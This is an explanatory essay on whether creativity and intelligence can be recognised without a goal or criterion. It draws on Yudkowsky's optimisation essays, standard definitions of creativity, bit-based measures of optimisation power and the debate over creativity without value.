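# Can creativity and intelligence be recognised without a goal or criterion?

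## What the question asks

People call an idea, artefact or performance creative when it is new and in some way good, and they call a person, animal or machine intelligent when it seems able to achieve things. Each judgement appears to need a standard, either a measure of what is good or a goal to be achieved. Philosophers, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether either judgement can be made without one. The usual word for such a standard is "criterion", which in the broadest sense means anything that ranks some outcomes above others. A criterion need not be moral, useful or anyone's conscious aim.

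Suppose a builder replaces a carriage's horses with a tank of flammable liquid and sets fire to the liquid, and the carriage drives away down the road. Before the internal combustion engine, this would have looked likely to destroy the carriage. People who saw it work would probably call it creative. They would not call it creative if the carriage had exploded, although the builder would have broken the same rule about keeping fire out of vehicles.

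Suppose also that a traveller on an alien planet comes across a machine. Its gears mesh, its cables carry heavy currents, and its metal parts have kept their shape. The traveller doesn't know what the machine is for, but concludes with some confidence that something intelligent built it. The criterion for the carriage is easy to name, since a carriage still has to take its passengers somewhere, but there seems to be no criterion for the machine.

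Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, used both examples in essays he published on consecutive days in November 2008. He argued that breaking the rules is creative only if the result is surprisingly good by some criterion. He also argued that recognising an intelligence requires some belief about its goals, "however abstract". On his account, the traveller holds such a belief without noticing it, roughly that the builders kept wanting the same sort of thing from one day to the next and so had a use for durable parts.

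### What a thing is, and how anyone can tell

Yudkowsky's claim about creativity is mainly about the solution, which has nothing to be good at without a criterion. His claim about intelligence is about what an observer has to believe. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse, but a thing can meet a criterion that no observer has applied to it. An ingenious proof, for example, solves its problem even if nobody reads it. An observer can also have excellent grounds for a judgement and be wrong.

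The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives an example of the second situation. Someone admires an arrangement of stones on a beach and calls it creative, then learns that wind and waves put the stones there. The stones are as pleasing as before, but the admirer may well stop calling the arrangement creative. Some philosophers conclude that judging a product creative always assumes something about the process behind it. Whether they are right depends on whether creativity requires a particular kind of process, which is disputed. The example does show that a judgement of creativity can rest on evidence about something other than the object itself.

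Goals may matter to what intelligence is but not to how it is recognised, or the reverse. Someone could think that intelligence consists in achieving goals, but that an observer can detect it without knowing the goals, for example from the quality of the workmanship. Someone else could think that intelligence consists in some internal organisation, and that achieved goals are only the evidence people usually have for it. So an argument about evidence does not refute a thesis about what intelligence is.

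### Two definitions of creativity

Psychologists mostly define creativity by two requirements. The best-known statement is from Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger's 2012 article, which Abraham (2023) quotes in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." Their article is still the most cited in the *Creativity Research Journal*, as Kim and Runco report in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. Other psychologists prefer "novel" or "unusual" to "original", and "useful", "fitting" or "appropriate" to "effective". Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, found a great many rival definitions in the research literature, but some version of this pair was by far the most common.

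The idea predates its label. Scholars usually credit the first formulation to the psychologist Morris Stein, who wrote in 1953 of "a novel work that is accepted as tenable or useful or satisfying". Many readers find the same idea in Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1790 that there can be "original nonsense" and that works of genius must therefore also be exemplary, though some philosophers dispute this reading. The definition requires more than novelty because a meaningless string of letters may be entirely new, yet hardly anyone wants to call it creative.

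The British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden added a third part, surprise. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she wrote that a creative person can produce things or thoughts that are "new, surprising, and valuable". The psychologist Jerome Bruner had anticipated her in 1962 when he called "effective surprise" the hallmark of a creative enterprise.

An idea can be new to the person who has it, which Boden calls psychological creativity, or new in all of human history, which she calls historical creativity. A twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve is creative in the psychological sense, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. An idea can surprise us because it is improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby, because it belongs to a familiar style of thinking but nobody had noticed it there, or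 because it seemed impossible until somebody had it. Boden doesn't list kinds of value, and she thinks nobody could, because values are hard to state, change over time and differ between groups.

If either definition is correct, Yudkowsky's claim about creativity follows almost immediately, since "effective" and "valuable" both imply a criterion. To reject the claim, a critic has to reject the second half of the standard definition, and some do. Both definitions also leave open the important question of who decides what is effective or valuable.

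### Whose criterion

There are at least four candidates: the maker, the individual judge, a community, and a standard that holds whatever anybody thinks.

Abraham criticises creativity research for confusing the maker with the judge. In a typical laboratory study, participants produce ideas and other people score them. The researchers then use the scores to draw conclusions about the participants' thinking, without asking whether the participants found their own ideas new or good. Stein had already warned against this. He wrote that a child who fixes a tricycle bell for the first time may go through the same stages as a genius at work, though the repaired bell is nothing new to anyone else. The repair can be a triumph by the child's criterion even though a panel of judges would see only a working bell.

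Most researchers let a community of experts decide what is creative. Kaufman and Baer (2012) defend this practice in *Beyond New and Appropriate*. Its standard form is the Consensual Assessment Technique, developed by the psychologist Teresa Amabile. Experts in a field independently rate a set of works, such as poems or collages. They are given no definition of creativity and use only their own sense of what is more or less creative. Their ratings tend to agree, so judges can apply a criterion that none of them has put into words.

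But a different community may have a different criterion. Kaufman, Baer and their co-workers collected poems and short stories from more than 200 college students and had both experts and over 100 other students rate them. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.71 for the stories, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.22 for the poems. The students' pooled ratings of the poems were still highly consistent (a reliability of 0.94, though it took 106 raters to reach that), so they seem to have been tracking something different from what the poets and critics were tracking. Kaufman and Baer conclude that the experts' opinion should prevail, because experts define what counts as creative in their field. That is a decision about whose criterion to use, and it can't be derived from the correlations.

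A criterion that doesn't depend on people is easiest to find in engineering. Boden mentions an early program for locating leaks in oil pipelines, whose answers are right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. But people are the ones who care about leaks, so whether the criterion is worth meeting is a separate question.

### Spaces, rankings and numbers

In the study of search and decision, a search space is the set of all possible solutions to a problem. For a lock with three dials of ten digits each, the space contains 1,000 settings, one of which opens the lock. A preference ordering ranks the members of the space from worst to best by some criterion. For the lock, it has only two ranks, open and shut.

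Interesting spaces are far larger, and a far smaller fraction of them is good. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which has on the order of 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a car of any kind, and most rearrangements of the air conditioner's parts alone would leave the car without a working one. Optimisation is a process that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high by some criterion and are rare in the space. Reliability matters because anyone might open one lock at the first try, but a person who opens twenty in a row at the first try is doing something other than guessing.

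A ranking of outcomes is sometimes not enough to decide what to do. Suppose someone prefers a day at the sea to a day at home, and a day at home to a day on a stranded train, and that the train to the sea breaks down one time in ten. To decide whether to go, the person needs more than this ranking, such as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. If the sea is 10, home is 6 and the stranded train is 0, the journey is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average, so the person should go. If home were 9.5 instead, the person should stay, even though the ranking is the same.

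A prior is the set of probabilities that an observer gives to hypotheses before seeing the evidence. For example, someone who takes a coin from a shop till might think it 9,999 times as likely to be fair as to be a trick coin that always lands heads. The difference between a real target and an invented one depends on these prior probabilities.

### The target painted around the arrow

If every judgement of creativity or intelligence needs a criterion, someone can easily supply one by looking at the result and declaring that it was the goal. An old story shows what is wrong with this. Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter II* attributes one version to Jacob Kranz, an eighteenth-century Jewish preacher known as the Dubner Maggid. In it, a traveller in a forest finds tree after tree with an arrow in the exact centre of a target. When he asks the boy with the bow how he does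 it, the boy says that he shoots first and draws the target afterwards.

The logician John Venn told a similar story in 1866 about a gun and a barn door, as the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers recounts in *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter* (Bayesian Spectacles, 2018). Wagenmakers distinguishes it from a trick described by Cicero, in which an archer shoots at a fixed target all day until he hits it. Cicero's archer meets a genuine criterion, but his hit is weak evidence of his skill. The same is true when somebody picks the best of a thousand attempts and shows only that one.

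The boy's targets prove nothing because no shot could have missed them. *Draft: Detecting optimization*, an unfinished essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the same problem with goals as a paradox. If any ranking of outcomes may count as a goal, then any process is a superb optimiser for wherever it happened to end up. The essay's answer comes from probability theory, which a coin can illustrate.

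If the coin from the till is tossed 20 times, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, and a fair coin produces each with the same probability. If all 20 tosses land heads, the odds that it is the trick coin rise by a factor of 1,048,576, because the trick coin was certain to give this result and a fair coin had about one chance in a million. The odds go from 9,999 to 1 against the trick coin to about 105 to 1 in its favour.

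Now suppose the tosses give a jumbled sequence, and a bystander says somebody must have rigged the coin to produce exactly that sequence. This hypothesis also makes the result certain, so its odds relative to a fair coin rise by the same factor of 1,048,576. But there was a similar hypothesis for every possible sequence, and nobody had a reason to favour one over another. If the observer gave rigging of any sort one chance in 10,000, that chance is divided equally among the 1,048,576 sequences. The division cancels the increase, so the odds against rigging are 9,999 to 1, as they were before the first toss.

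A criterion does not have to come first in time. A run of 20 heads is evidence against chance, even though hardly anyone thinks about such a run before it happens. The essay's more striking case is a sequence that looks random until someone notices that it spells out the digits of pi in binary, and an observer who learns this is right to stop believing in chance. Both patterns are short to describe, and a sensible prior gave them a noticeable share of probability before any coin was tossed. A criterion is external if it is independent of the particular output, so that the output could have failed it, no matter when someone thinks of it.

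The economist Robin Hanson raised the same worry about minds in a comment on *Optimization*. His concern was that without a narrow enough prior over possible preferences, we could explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some preference. Yudkowsky replied that a supposed preference has to let us predict outcomes in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. The chess computer Deep Blue passes this test because an opponent who assumes that it is trying to win can predict the result of the game without being able to predict the moves. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) adds that the supposed goal must do better than a plainer description. For example, saying that a coin wants to come up heads adds nothing to saying that it always does.

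### Three strengths of the thesis

The claim that recognising creativity or intelligence requires a criterion is stronger or weaker depending on how much the observer must know about that criterion. Much of the disagreement arises because some people attack one version of the claim while others defend another.

The specific-goal version requires the observer to know, or guess correctly, what the thing is for. This fits the carriage, which nobody could admire as a solution without knowing that it was meant to travel. It fits the alien machine badly, and it would also rule out much of the ordinary admiration people feel for tools whose purpose they have never learned.

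The general-assumption version requires only a broad assumption about goals, for instance that they stay fairly stable, or that whoever made an object had some use for transmitting force from one place to another. Yudkowsky's claim about intelligence is of this kind. So, roughly, is the position of a reader who trusts that a poem succeeds by a standard poets share but could not say what the standard is. The difficulty is how little the assumption may contain. If "the builders wanted something or other" were sufficient, no counterexample could refute the thesis, but it would also have almost no content, because the boy in the forest could meet that condition with his paint.

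The no-assumption version denies the thesis. It holds that novelty, complexity or fine workmanship can be enough for recognising creativity or intelligence, and that beliefs about goals are not essential. Showing this would require an observer who reliably identifies creative or intelligent things without having any beliefs about goals, even unspoken ones. This is hard to show with humans, because a person examining an alien machine would already know what gears are useful for.

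## Creative surprise as an unexpectedly good solution

Yudkowsky thinks that however many rules creative people break, a surprise must be a good solution to count as creative. He reaches this requirement by asking which surprises people call creative. His essay on creativity begins with a reason to doubt that creativity could have a criterion, which is that creative people keep breaking rules. People ran away from fire until somebody domesticated it, and milk was expected to spoil until somebody made cheese. Anyone who writes down what counts as creative therefore seems to give creative people another rule to break.

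An event can be improbable without being creative. If a quantum experiment produces an outcome that had a probability of one in a million, the outcome is surprising, but nobody would call it creative. Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, measures surprise by the number of bits needed to report an event, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An efficient code uses short messages for common events and long ones for rare events, so reporting an event of probability *p* takes about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits. The quantum outcome takes about 20 bits, as does any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses, however ordinary it looks.

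Breaking a rule is not enough to make something creative either. Yudkowsky imagines an engineer who, before anyone had built an engine, devised a code for describing effective vehicles, with short symbols for horses and long ones for flammable liquid. The engineer is 99.99% sure that an effective vehicle is not on fire, so describing a burning one requires a special 14-bit prefix. A carriage that drives away and one that explodes both need this prefix, and they differ only in whether they still transport their passengers.

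Yudkowsky concludes that without a criterion, every point in the design space would be as good as any other, and no design would be a solution. He therefore defines a creative surprise as an idea that ranks high in the observer's preference ordering but low in the observer's search ordering, the order in which the observer would have thought of the possibilities. The criterion may be several steps removed from the object. For example, an office worker who replaces the car with a video link no longer uses a vehicle, but still wants to talk to colleagues.

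The conclusion about solutions is hard to dispute, because a solution has to solve something. The choice of example is weaker, because engineering has many criteria, and a critic can deny that everything creative is a solution in the way an engine is.

A critic can also explain the coin tosses differently. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) describes a theory by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a stimulus interests an observer when it improves the observer's ability to predict. Watching television static doesn't help anyone predict more static, so the theory excludes noise without a test of usefulness. It handles the carriages less well, because the first person to see petrol explode learns a great deal from it but would still not call the wreck a creative vehicle. Ranking stimuli by how much they teach is also a criterion in the broad sense, even if nobody set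 out to meet it.

### Sixteen carriages in a million

Suppose there are 2<sup>20</sup> possible designs for a carriage, a little over a million, and 16 of them can carry a passenger. Specifying any one design takes 20 bits, whether or not it works. But a builder who picked a design at random would find a working one with probability 16/2<sup>20</sup> = 2<sup>−16</sup>, or one in 65,536.

*Measuring Optimization Power* turns this into a score, the base-two logarithm of the number of all possible outcomes divided by the number at least as good as the one achieved. Since 16 of the 2<sup>20</sup> possible carriage designs work, a working carriage scores log<sub>2</sub>(2<sup>20</sup>/16), or 16 bits. An exploding one scores zero because every design is at least as good. A success can score higher under a more demanding criterion. If the passengers also care about speed, the fastest of the 16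 working designs scores 20 bits, the second fastest 19 and the fourth fastest 18.

In *Calibrated Surprise*, Zou and Xu (2026) propose a similar subtraction as a measure of good writing, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the reader's uncertainty about a writer's choice before considering any constraints, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left after considering plot, character, theme and style. In the carriage example, learning that the design works reduces the uncertainty from 20 bits to 4, so the difference is again 16. Gibberish has a high H(X), but the constraints don't reduce that uncertainty, so gibberish scores zero.

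To test the formula, Zou and Xu used a language model's probabilities in place of a reader's. They compared 20 literary passages with deliberately degraded versions, and the original scored higher every time. This suggests the measure can detect damage, which is easier than telling an inspired passage from a competent one. Zou and Xu also argue that tighter constraints automatically make the surviving choices surprising. The carriage example shows why this doesn't follow. The 20 bits come from the number of designs, so they stay at 20 however much the passengers demand. Constraints can also lead to a cliché. If the conventions of a detective story require the detective to name the murderer in the last chapter, readers will expect it.

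The number of bits depends on what would have happened without any effort to reach the goal. *How to measure optimisation power*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the usual definition appeals to "a million random tries" without explaining what a random try is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) suggests replacing the simple count with a default probability distribution, which gives the chance of each outcome if nobody acts or if somebody takes a standard action. If the standard action in a workshop is to alter one part of an existing wagon, and one in four altered wagons still runs, then a running wagon from this workshop shows only 2 bits.

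The bits also don't measure effort or ingenuity. Like Cicero's archer, a builder can rely on many tries. With 65,536 random tries, the builder has about a 63% chance of finding at least one working design, and a visitor who sees only that design would credit it with 16 bits. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more, although both are equally easy to press. The bits measure how small the target was, so the observer still needs other evidence to tell how the builder hit it.

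### The same engine for two observers

The preference ordering alone can't explain creative surprise, because not every good solution surprises people. Suppose a coachbuilder searching through the million designs would start with those that use horses and reach the engine at about number 700,000. An artillery officer, who has spent years watching burning powder push a ball along a tube, would reach it at number 40. They agree about what a carriage is for, so the engine scores 16 bits for both, but the coachbuilder is astonished while the officer is only mildly pleased. After the demonstration, the engine moves to the front of the coachbuilder's search order too, so a second engine causes no surprise even though it runs just as well.

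The same thing happens to whole audiences. Zou and Xu write that *The Godfather* greatly surprised people by portraying criminals as dignified, and that so many later films and books copied this portrayal that it is now ordinary. *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (2013), which is partly about inventing recipes, measures a new dish's novelty by how much it changes an observer's beliefs about existing dishes. The same dish can therefore be novel to one diner and familiar to another.

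Observers also discount whatever they find easy. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that an obvious solution doesn't impress a human, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would struggle to find it. Someone who understands how a chess program works may likewise credit only its programmers, and only once, however many games it wins. Yudkowsky therefore warns against treating impressiveness as a basic measure, since it depends so much on who is judging.

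The order in which a search tries candidates matters more when good solutions are rarer. In *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, Ventura and Brown treat every search strategy as an ordering of the space and calculate how many good items the space contains. Of the 17,576 three-letter strings, 1,340 (7.6%) are valid words in the Scrabble dictionary, so almost any ordering soon finds one. Alphabetical order reaches "aah" on the eighth try. But they estimate that the fraction of all possible 410-page books that consist entirely of English words, even words that make no sense together, is about 10<sup>−655,980</sup>. Nearly every ordering is hopeless in such a space, and Ventura and Brown remark that any strategy that succeeds will look creative.

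### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

So far the observer could see whether the carriage ran, but people often have to react to a surprising choice before they know how it will turn out. *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) examines this case with a thought experiment about chess.

Yudkowsky, who describes himself as a very weak player, imagines giving a probability to every move that the former world champion Garry Kasparov might make in any position. He supposes that these probabilities are well calibrated, so that Kasparov makes the moves labelled 10% about one time in ten. He then imagines a computer that chooses its moves at random with exactly these probabilities, so his forecast in any position is the same for the computer as for Kasparov. Yet he expects to beat the computer easily and to lose badly to Kasparov. He is delighted when the computer makes a move he thought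 very unlikely, but groans when Kasparov makes one.

A numerical example shows how this can be true. Take 1,000 positions in which a weak player thinks there is a 2% chance that the opponent will sacrifice a queen. Suppose the sacrifice wins in 20 of these positions and loses in the rest, and the weak player can't tell which are which. Kasparov can, so he makes the sacrifice in those 20. The computer also makes it about 20 times, but at random, so on average fewer than one of its sacrifices wins. The 2% forecast is right for both opponents, but the weak player also knows that Kasparov's choices depend on whether the move helps him win.

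Observers who believe that a player is skilled and trying to win can therefore treat an improbable move as evidence of a good one. Yudkowsky calls this a balance between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes, and thinks it distinguishes intelligence from noise. This description is slightly too broad because, as one commenter pointed out, an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable and will predictably lose. To distinguish intelligence from noise, the predictable outcome must also be one that the player prefers and would rarely reach by chance.

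### Implausible utility

Tsao, Ting and Johnson, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, published a related account in 2019. They define a creative outcome as "implausible utility", meaning that an idea turns out to be useful when people had expected it not to be. They started from a formula by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, *c* = *u*(1 − *p*)(1 − *v*), where *u* is the idea's eventual usefulness, *p* the probability that anyone would have proposed it, and *v* how far its usefulness was known beforehand. They kept *u* and replaced the other two factors with a single quantity, learning:

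*c* = *u* × *l*

Learning, *l*, is the change in people's beliefs about how useful the idea is, from before a trial to after it. If both sets of beliefs are bell curves, then

*l* = ln(1 + *b*) − 1/2 + 1/(2(1 + *b*)<sup>2</sup>) + *s*<sup>2</sup>

Here *b* measures how much the trial narrowed the curve, and equals the drop in the standard deviation divided by the final standard deviation. The surprise, *s*, is the distance between the old and new averages, divided by √2 times the old standard deviation. Because *s* is squared and *b* mostly enters through a logarithm, a large shift in the average counts for far more than a gain in precision.

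Suppose people rate usefulness from 0 to 1, and a trial halves the standard deviation of their beliefs from 0.2 to 0.1. The formula then gives these results for three vehicles:

| Vehicle | Expected usefulness | Actual usefulness | Learning | Creative outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine that nobody believed in | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Wagon that everybody trusted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
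| Promising design that explodes | 0.9 | 0 | 10.4 | 0 |

The exploding design is the one we learn the most from, but it scores zero for creative surprise, a result that was hard to get from Schmidhuber's theory. Tsao and his co-authors call an outcome like the explosion "problem finding" and accept that it may lead to a creative idea later.

Their account adds to Yudkowsky's by specifying that the surprise must be about what is useful. A strange sequence of coin tosses changes nobody's beliefs about that, so it produces no learning. Their account also allows for a delay before people recognise how something is useful. Physicists demonstrated the laser in 1960, and many people thought of it as an invention that still needed an application. Its importance for fibre-optic communication became clear only in the 1970s. An account that relies on a preference ordering the observer already knows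 how to apply leaves out this delay.

But the two accounts disagree about some ideas, and Yudkowsky's seems to handle these better. According to a famous story, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss added the numbers from 1 to 100 by noticing that they form 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Anyone who hears the trick sees at once that it works. Tsao and his co-authors therefore class it as overlooked low-hanging fruit, useful but uncreative, because it overturns no belief about what is useful. Most people would call it creative, and the search ordering explains why, since the trick is excellent and hardly anybody thinks of it.

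Several other formulas also multiply their terms. Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, multiply newness, value and surprise, each weighted according to the field, and apply the result to chess moves and paintings. Kim and Runco use a weighted geometric mean instead, because simple multiplication turns two middling ratings of 0.5 into a poor 0.25. They reject addition because it would reward an aeroplane made of cinder blocks for its originality alone.

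All of these formulas give zero when the value is zero. Their designers built this in, so a good fit with the data on chess or painting doesn't establish that creativity needs a criterion. Paintings present a further difficulty, since Yang and Tuzhilin suggest market price as one possible measure of an artwork's value, but buyers may pay more for a painting because they already think it creative.

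### Art that claims to break every rule

Art with no target would be a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim. He discusses modern artists who say they want to break all the rules, including the rule that art must aim at something. He replies that even a blank canvas hangs on a wall in a frame. He then imagines bolder works: somebody else's heap of garbage, a performance that never took place, and a non-performance that nobody knows never took place. Even the most indulgent committee would refuse to fund the last one. He concludes that modern art does have a criterion, which is to win the praise of sophisticated critics for breaking rules while keeping a straight face.

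His sequence of examples does establish that at least one convention survives, since a work that nobody presents to anybody can't succeed as art in public. But this rule is very weak, and it would apply equally to a joke or a business plan.

The more specific rules are doubtful. Yudkowsky says that a realistic landscape would be rejected because modern art must not delight an untrained novice. This claim could have been false, so it is not a criterion made up afterwards to fit the art. But some of his readers thought it was false. One listed four exhibitions from a recent visit to the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art and said that all of them would delight a novice and none was there because critics had praised its rule-breaking. The same reader defended John Cage's *4′33″*, in which the performers make no deliberate sound, as a work that had taught him something about listening. This defence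 weakens Yudkowsky's description of modern art but supports his general thesis, because the reader was judging the work by a different criterion that he thought it met.

The rule about critics' praise is harder to assess. A work can fail to win praise, so the criterion is external. But the rule doesn't predict which works critics will praise, and someone who waits for the reviews can fit it to any result. It would have more content if critics independently agreed about works that were new to them. Even then, their agreement would be evidence that they share a standard, not that Yudkowsky's cynical view of it is right. He identified a few conventions that rule out extreme cases, but his account of the rest is a caricature.

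Another reader objected to Yudkowsky's claim that static is only noise, arguing that randomness can be beautiful and citing the night sky. The reader is right that an unplanned scatter of points can rank high in someone's preferences. But if half of all possible scatters would please that person equally well, producing one of them shows only one bit of optimisation. The definition of creative surprise requires a pleasing result with a low place in the search ordering, but not a narrow target.

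### New goals and games without an end

People sometimes seem creative because they change what they are trying to do, but Yudkowsky argues that they are giving up an instrumental goal while keeping a further goal that it served. In his example, someone wants horses to pull a carriage so they can get to the supermarket, to buy food, to avoid starving. That person could creatively use an engine, walk, go to a restaurant, grow vegetables, or even find a way to run the body on electricity. Deciding to prefer starvation, he says, would not be creative.

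This reply works for instrumental goals but is less convincing for terminal goals, which people want for their own sake. Starving is an unimpressive new preference, but that doesn't show that every new preference is unimpressive. Yudkowsky also argues from moral progress. People who think the abolition of slavery was an improvement can't also think that any other change of values would have been as good, so they must be using some criterion to compare the changes. He is right, but the criterion may be a product of the change. Anyone who comes to prefer B to A will regard the switch as an improvement, and would have said the same after switching from B to A. To avoid fitting the criterion to the outcome, they need a standard that doesn't simply restate the new preference, such as a reason their earlier self would also have accepted.

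A similar problem came up in the comments on *Optimization*. Yudkowsky had written there that people who dig for geothermal energy to light their homes have the same goal as candle makers, but reach it through parts of the world that candle makers knew nothing about. A commenter replied that some people want to experience forms of value they cannot yet imagine, and that this could not be an optimisation problem because optimisation takes place over a known set of states. The commenter has a point, since the geothermal example explains how unforeseen means can serve an old goal, but not how someone could rank an unforeseen goal in advance.

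Games played for their own sake still have a criterion, though they look like another exception. The religious scholar James Carse distinguished finite games, which have fixed rules and a winner, from infinite games, which people play in order to keep playing. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that optimising an infinite game makes no sense. Another replied, drawing on her own childhood, that nobody wins at playing house but children can play it better, for example by sharing and settling quarrels so that everyone enjoys it. Yudkowsky added that a preference can be about a whole course of events rather than how things end. These replies succeed because the players' enjoyment is a criterion, which a child meets by coming up with a twist that delights the others and fails by making them all go home. Novelty search, a computer method that rewards a result for being different from earlier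 ones, is a harder case because the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone enjoys the result.

### A searcher who always looks in the right place

Another objection is that if creative surprise requires a good solution that comes late in the search ordering, someone who always thought of the best solution first would never experience it. One reader concluded that creativity is useless to anyone with a correct search ordering, while another said that creativity is just having a good search ordering.

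Solved games come close to this situation. Noughts and crosses has only 765 essentially different positions, and Ventura and Brown note that eight rules, applied in order, guarantee a player at least a draw. Draughts has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, and the program Chinook can play it without losing. Human players can't follow Chinook's full solution, so Ventura and Brown suggest that draughts may still have room for human creativity, though it has none left for the computer.

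Yudkowsky can accept all of this. His definition makes surprise relative to an observer, and a perfect searcher's solutions would still surprise everybody else. They would also be just as good, because their place in the preference ordering hasn't changed. The objection does show that the word "creative" is ambiguous. Calling a solution creative can describe an observer's reaction, but calling a person creative usually means that they can find good solutions where others would not have looked, and those solutions may seem obvious to them.

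## Whether a creative thing must be valuable

Yudkowsky and Tsao's group both count a result as creative only if it is good by some criterion. The philosophers Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, reject that requirement. They agree that creativity needs originality, but they think someone can be creative and still make only worthless or harmful things. If they are right, the standard definition is wrong to require value as well as originality, and creativity may not need a criterion.

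### Cruel inventions and failed ones

A torturer can be creative in devising new torments, and a serial killer in finding new ways to murder people. Hills and Bird think this creativity makes the crimes worse, rather than being a small good that the harm outweighs. In 1954 the psychologist Carl Rogers, whom Livingston cites in *Explicating ‘creativity’*, wrote that someone who finds a way to relieve pain and someone who devises a subtler torture for political prisoners both seem creative. Researchers now call the torturer's kind malevolent creativity. The philosopher David Novitz preferred the term ingenious destruction, because he saw creating and destroying as opposites. But a torture device can hurt people without destroying them, as Livingston replies, and somebody still had to create it.

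The philosopher Berys Gaut accepts that creative things can be terrible, but defends a weaker value condition. According to Brainard's *What is Creativity?*, Gaut thinks creativity makes something a better member of its kind, which is good only if the kind itself is good. A creative murder is better as a murder, but that doesn't count in its favour. Brainard objects that some kinds, such as political speeches, are neither good nor bad, and that many things belong to several kinds, as when an electric shock device is both a medical device and a torture device. These objections make it harder to say when creativity is worth having, but they don't settle whether creative things must be good examples of some kind.

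Hills and Bird argue that a creative thing need not even be good of its kind. They imagine a torturer who builds a variation on the rack that kills people before they have suffered much. It is a bad torture device, yet its inventor may have been creative in thinking of it. In 1733 the Italian mathematician Girolamo Saccheri published several failed attempts to prove Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, and Hills and Bird add that later mathematicians got nothing from them. The composer Arseny Avraamov wrote a symphony for factory sirens and made sounds by drawing on the soundtrack of a film, and later generations seem to have treated his work as a dead end. Creative work doesn't even have to please its maker, since Johannes Brahms burned many of his own compositions.

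Saccheri is a weak example, because his book succeeded at something. He assumed that the postulate was false and worked out what would follow, hoping to reach a contradiction. He never found a genuine one, but most of what he derived is correct in hyperbolic geometry, which mathematicians developed a century later. Livingston thinks all creative failures succeed in part. An early aircraft that crashed because it lacked proper steering was creative if its wings produced enough lift to get it off the ground. But he thinks someone who invents an elaborate and hopeless chess opening has not been creative. He defines creativity as originality in devising an effective means to an end, however bad the end.

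In *The Value of Malevolent Creativity*, Pearson (2020) objects that people may call a terrorist plot creative even if the police foil it and it achieves nothing. But the plot could still have been a good plan if it failed only because of bad luck. Hills and Bird can refute Livingston only with an idea that had no merit even as a plan. It isn't clear that the new rack is such an idea, since it does at least hurt people.

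A thing can meet a criterion without being valuable, because the criterion may not be worth meeting. Livingston describes a torturer who hates cravings he can't control but keeps finding ingenious ways to satisfy them. His inventions meet a criterion that nobody, including him, thinks worth meeting. A maker can also aim at a criterion and fail to meet it.

| Example | Valuable? | Meets a criterion? | Aimed at it? | Creative? |
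|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture device that works | No | Yes, it causes pain | Yes | Most say yes |
| Torture device that kills too soon | No | Not the intended one | Yes | Hills and Bird say yes |
| Pearl made by an oyster | Yes | Yes, it is beautiful | No | Gaut says no |
| Letters typed at random | No | No | No | Most say no |

In these examples, creativity is more closely linked to pursuing a goal than to value or success. But pursuing a goal is not enough, because people often do so in unoriginal ways.

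### What a judge of the bridge has to know

Hills and Bird also argue that people can recognise creativity without assessing the value of what it produced. Their example is Stephenson's Britannia Bridge of 1850, which carried a railway across the Menai Strait to Anglesey. The bridge needed long spans so that ships could pass underneath, and it had to be strong enough for locomotives and freight. Stephenson built it from two rectangular wrought-iron tubes, which raised the longest span in that material from 10 metres to 140. They say people can see that this was creative without knowing whether the bridge was beautiful, whether Anglesey benefited from the railway, or even whether long spans are better than short ones.

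They are right about all of that, but the judge they describe still knows what problem Stephenson had to solve. Without the ships and the trains, the judge would know only that someone laid two enormous iron tubes across a strait. That is unusual, but it is hard to see how anyone could call it clever without knowing what the tubes had to do. The tubes could also have failed to do it, for example by buckling under a train. So the judge ignores the bridge's final worth but still applies an external criterion, which combines length and strength.

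Hills and Bird could reply that a judge needs to know the problem but not whether the solution works. They use Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines to make this point in a companion article, *Against creativity* (2018). Sánchez-Dorado (2020), in *Novel & worthy*, quotes them as saying that we can see Leonardo's creativity in the designs without knowing whether they "stood any chance of working". She agrees, but thinks that anyone who calls the sketches creative already gives them a limited kind of value. The sketches extended earlier studies of flight and helped to show that humans have too little power for their weight to fly like birds, though they might be able to glide.

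Most people who admire the sketches know nothing about this history, so their judgement can't depend on it. But they know that the drawings show flying machines, and they probably have some idea of what a promising one would look like. A drawing of a man flapping two dinner plates would impress them less, although neither design would fly. The philosopher James Grant argues that an idea is creative only if it was reasonable for its maker to think it would achieve something. Hills and Bird reject this requirement, but it explains why some failures look more creative than others.

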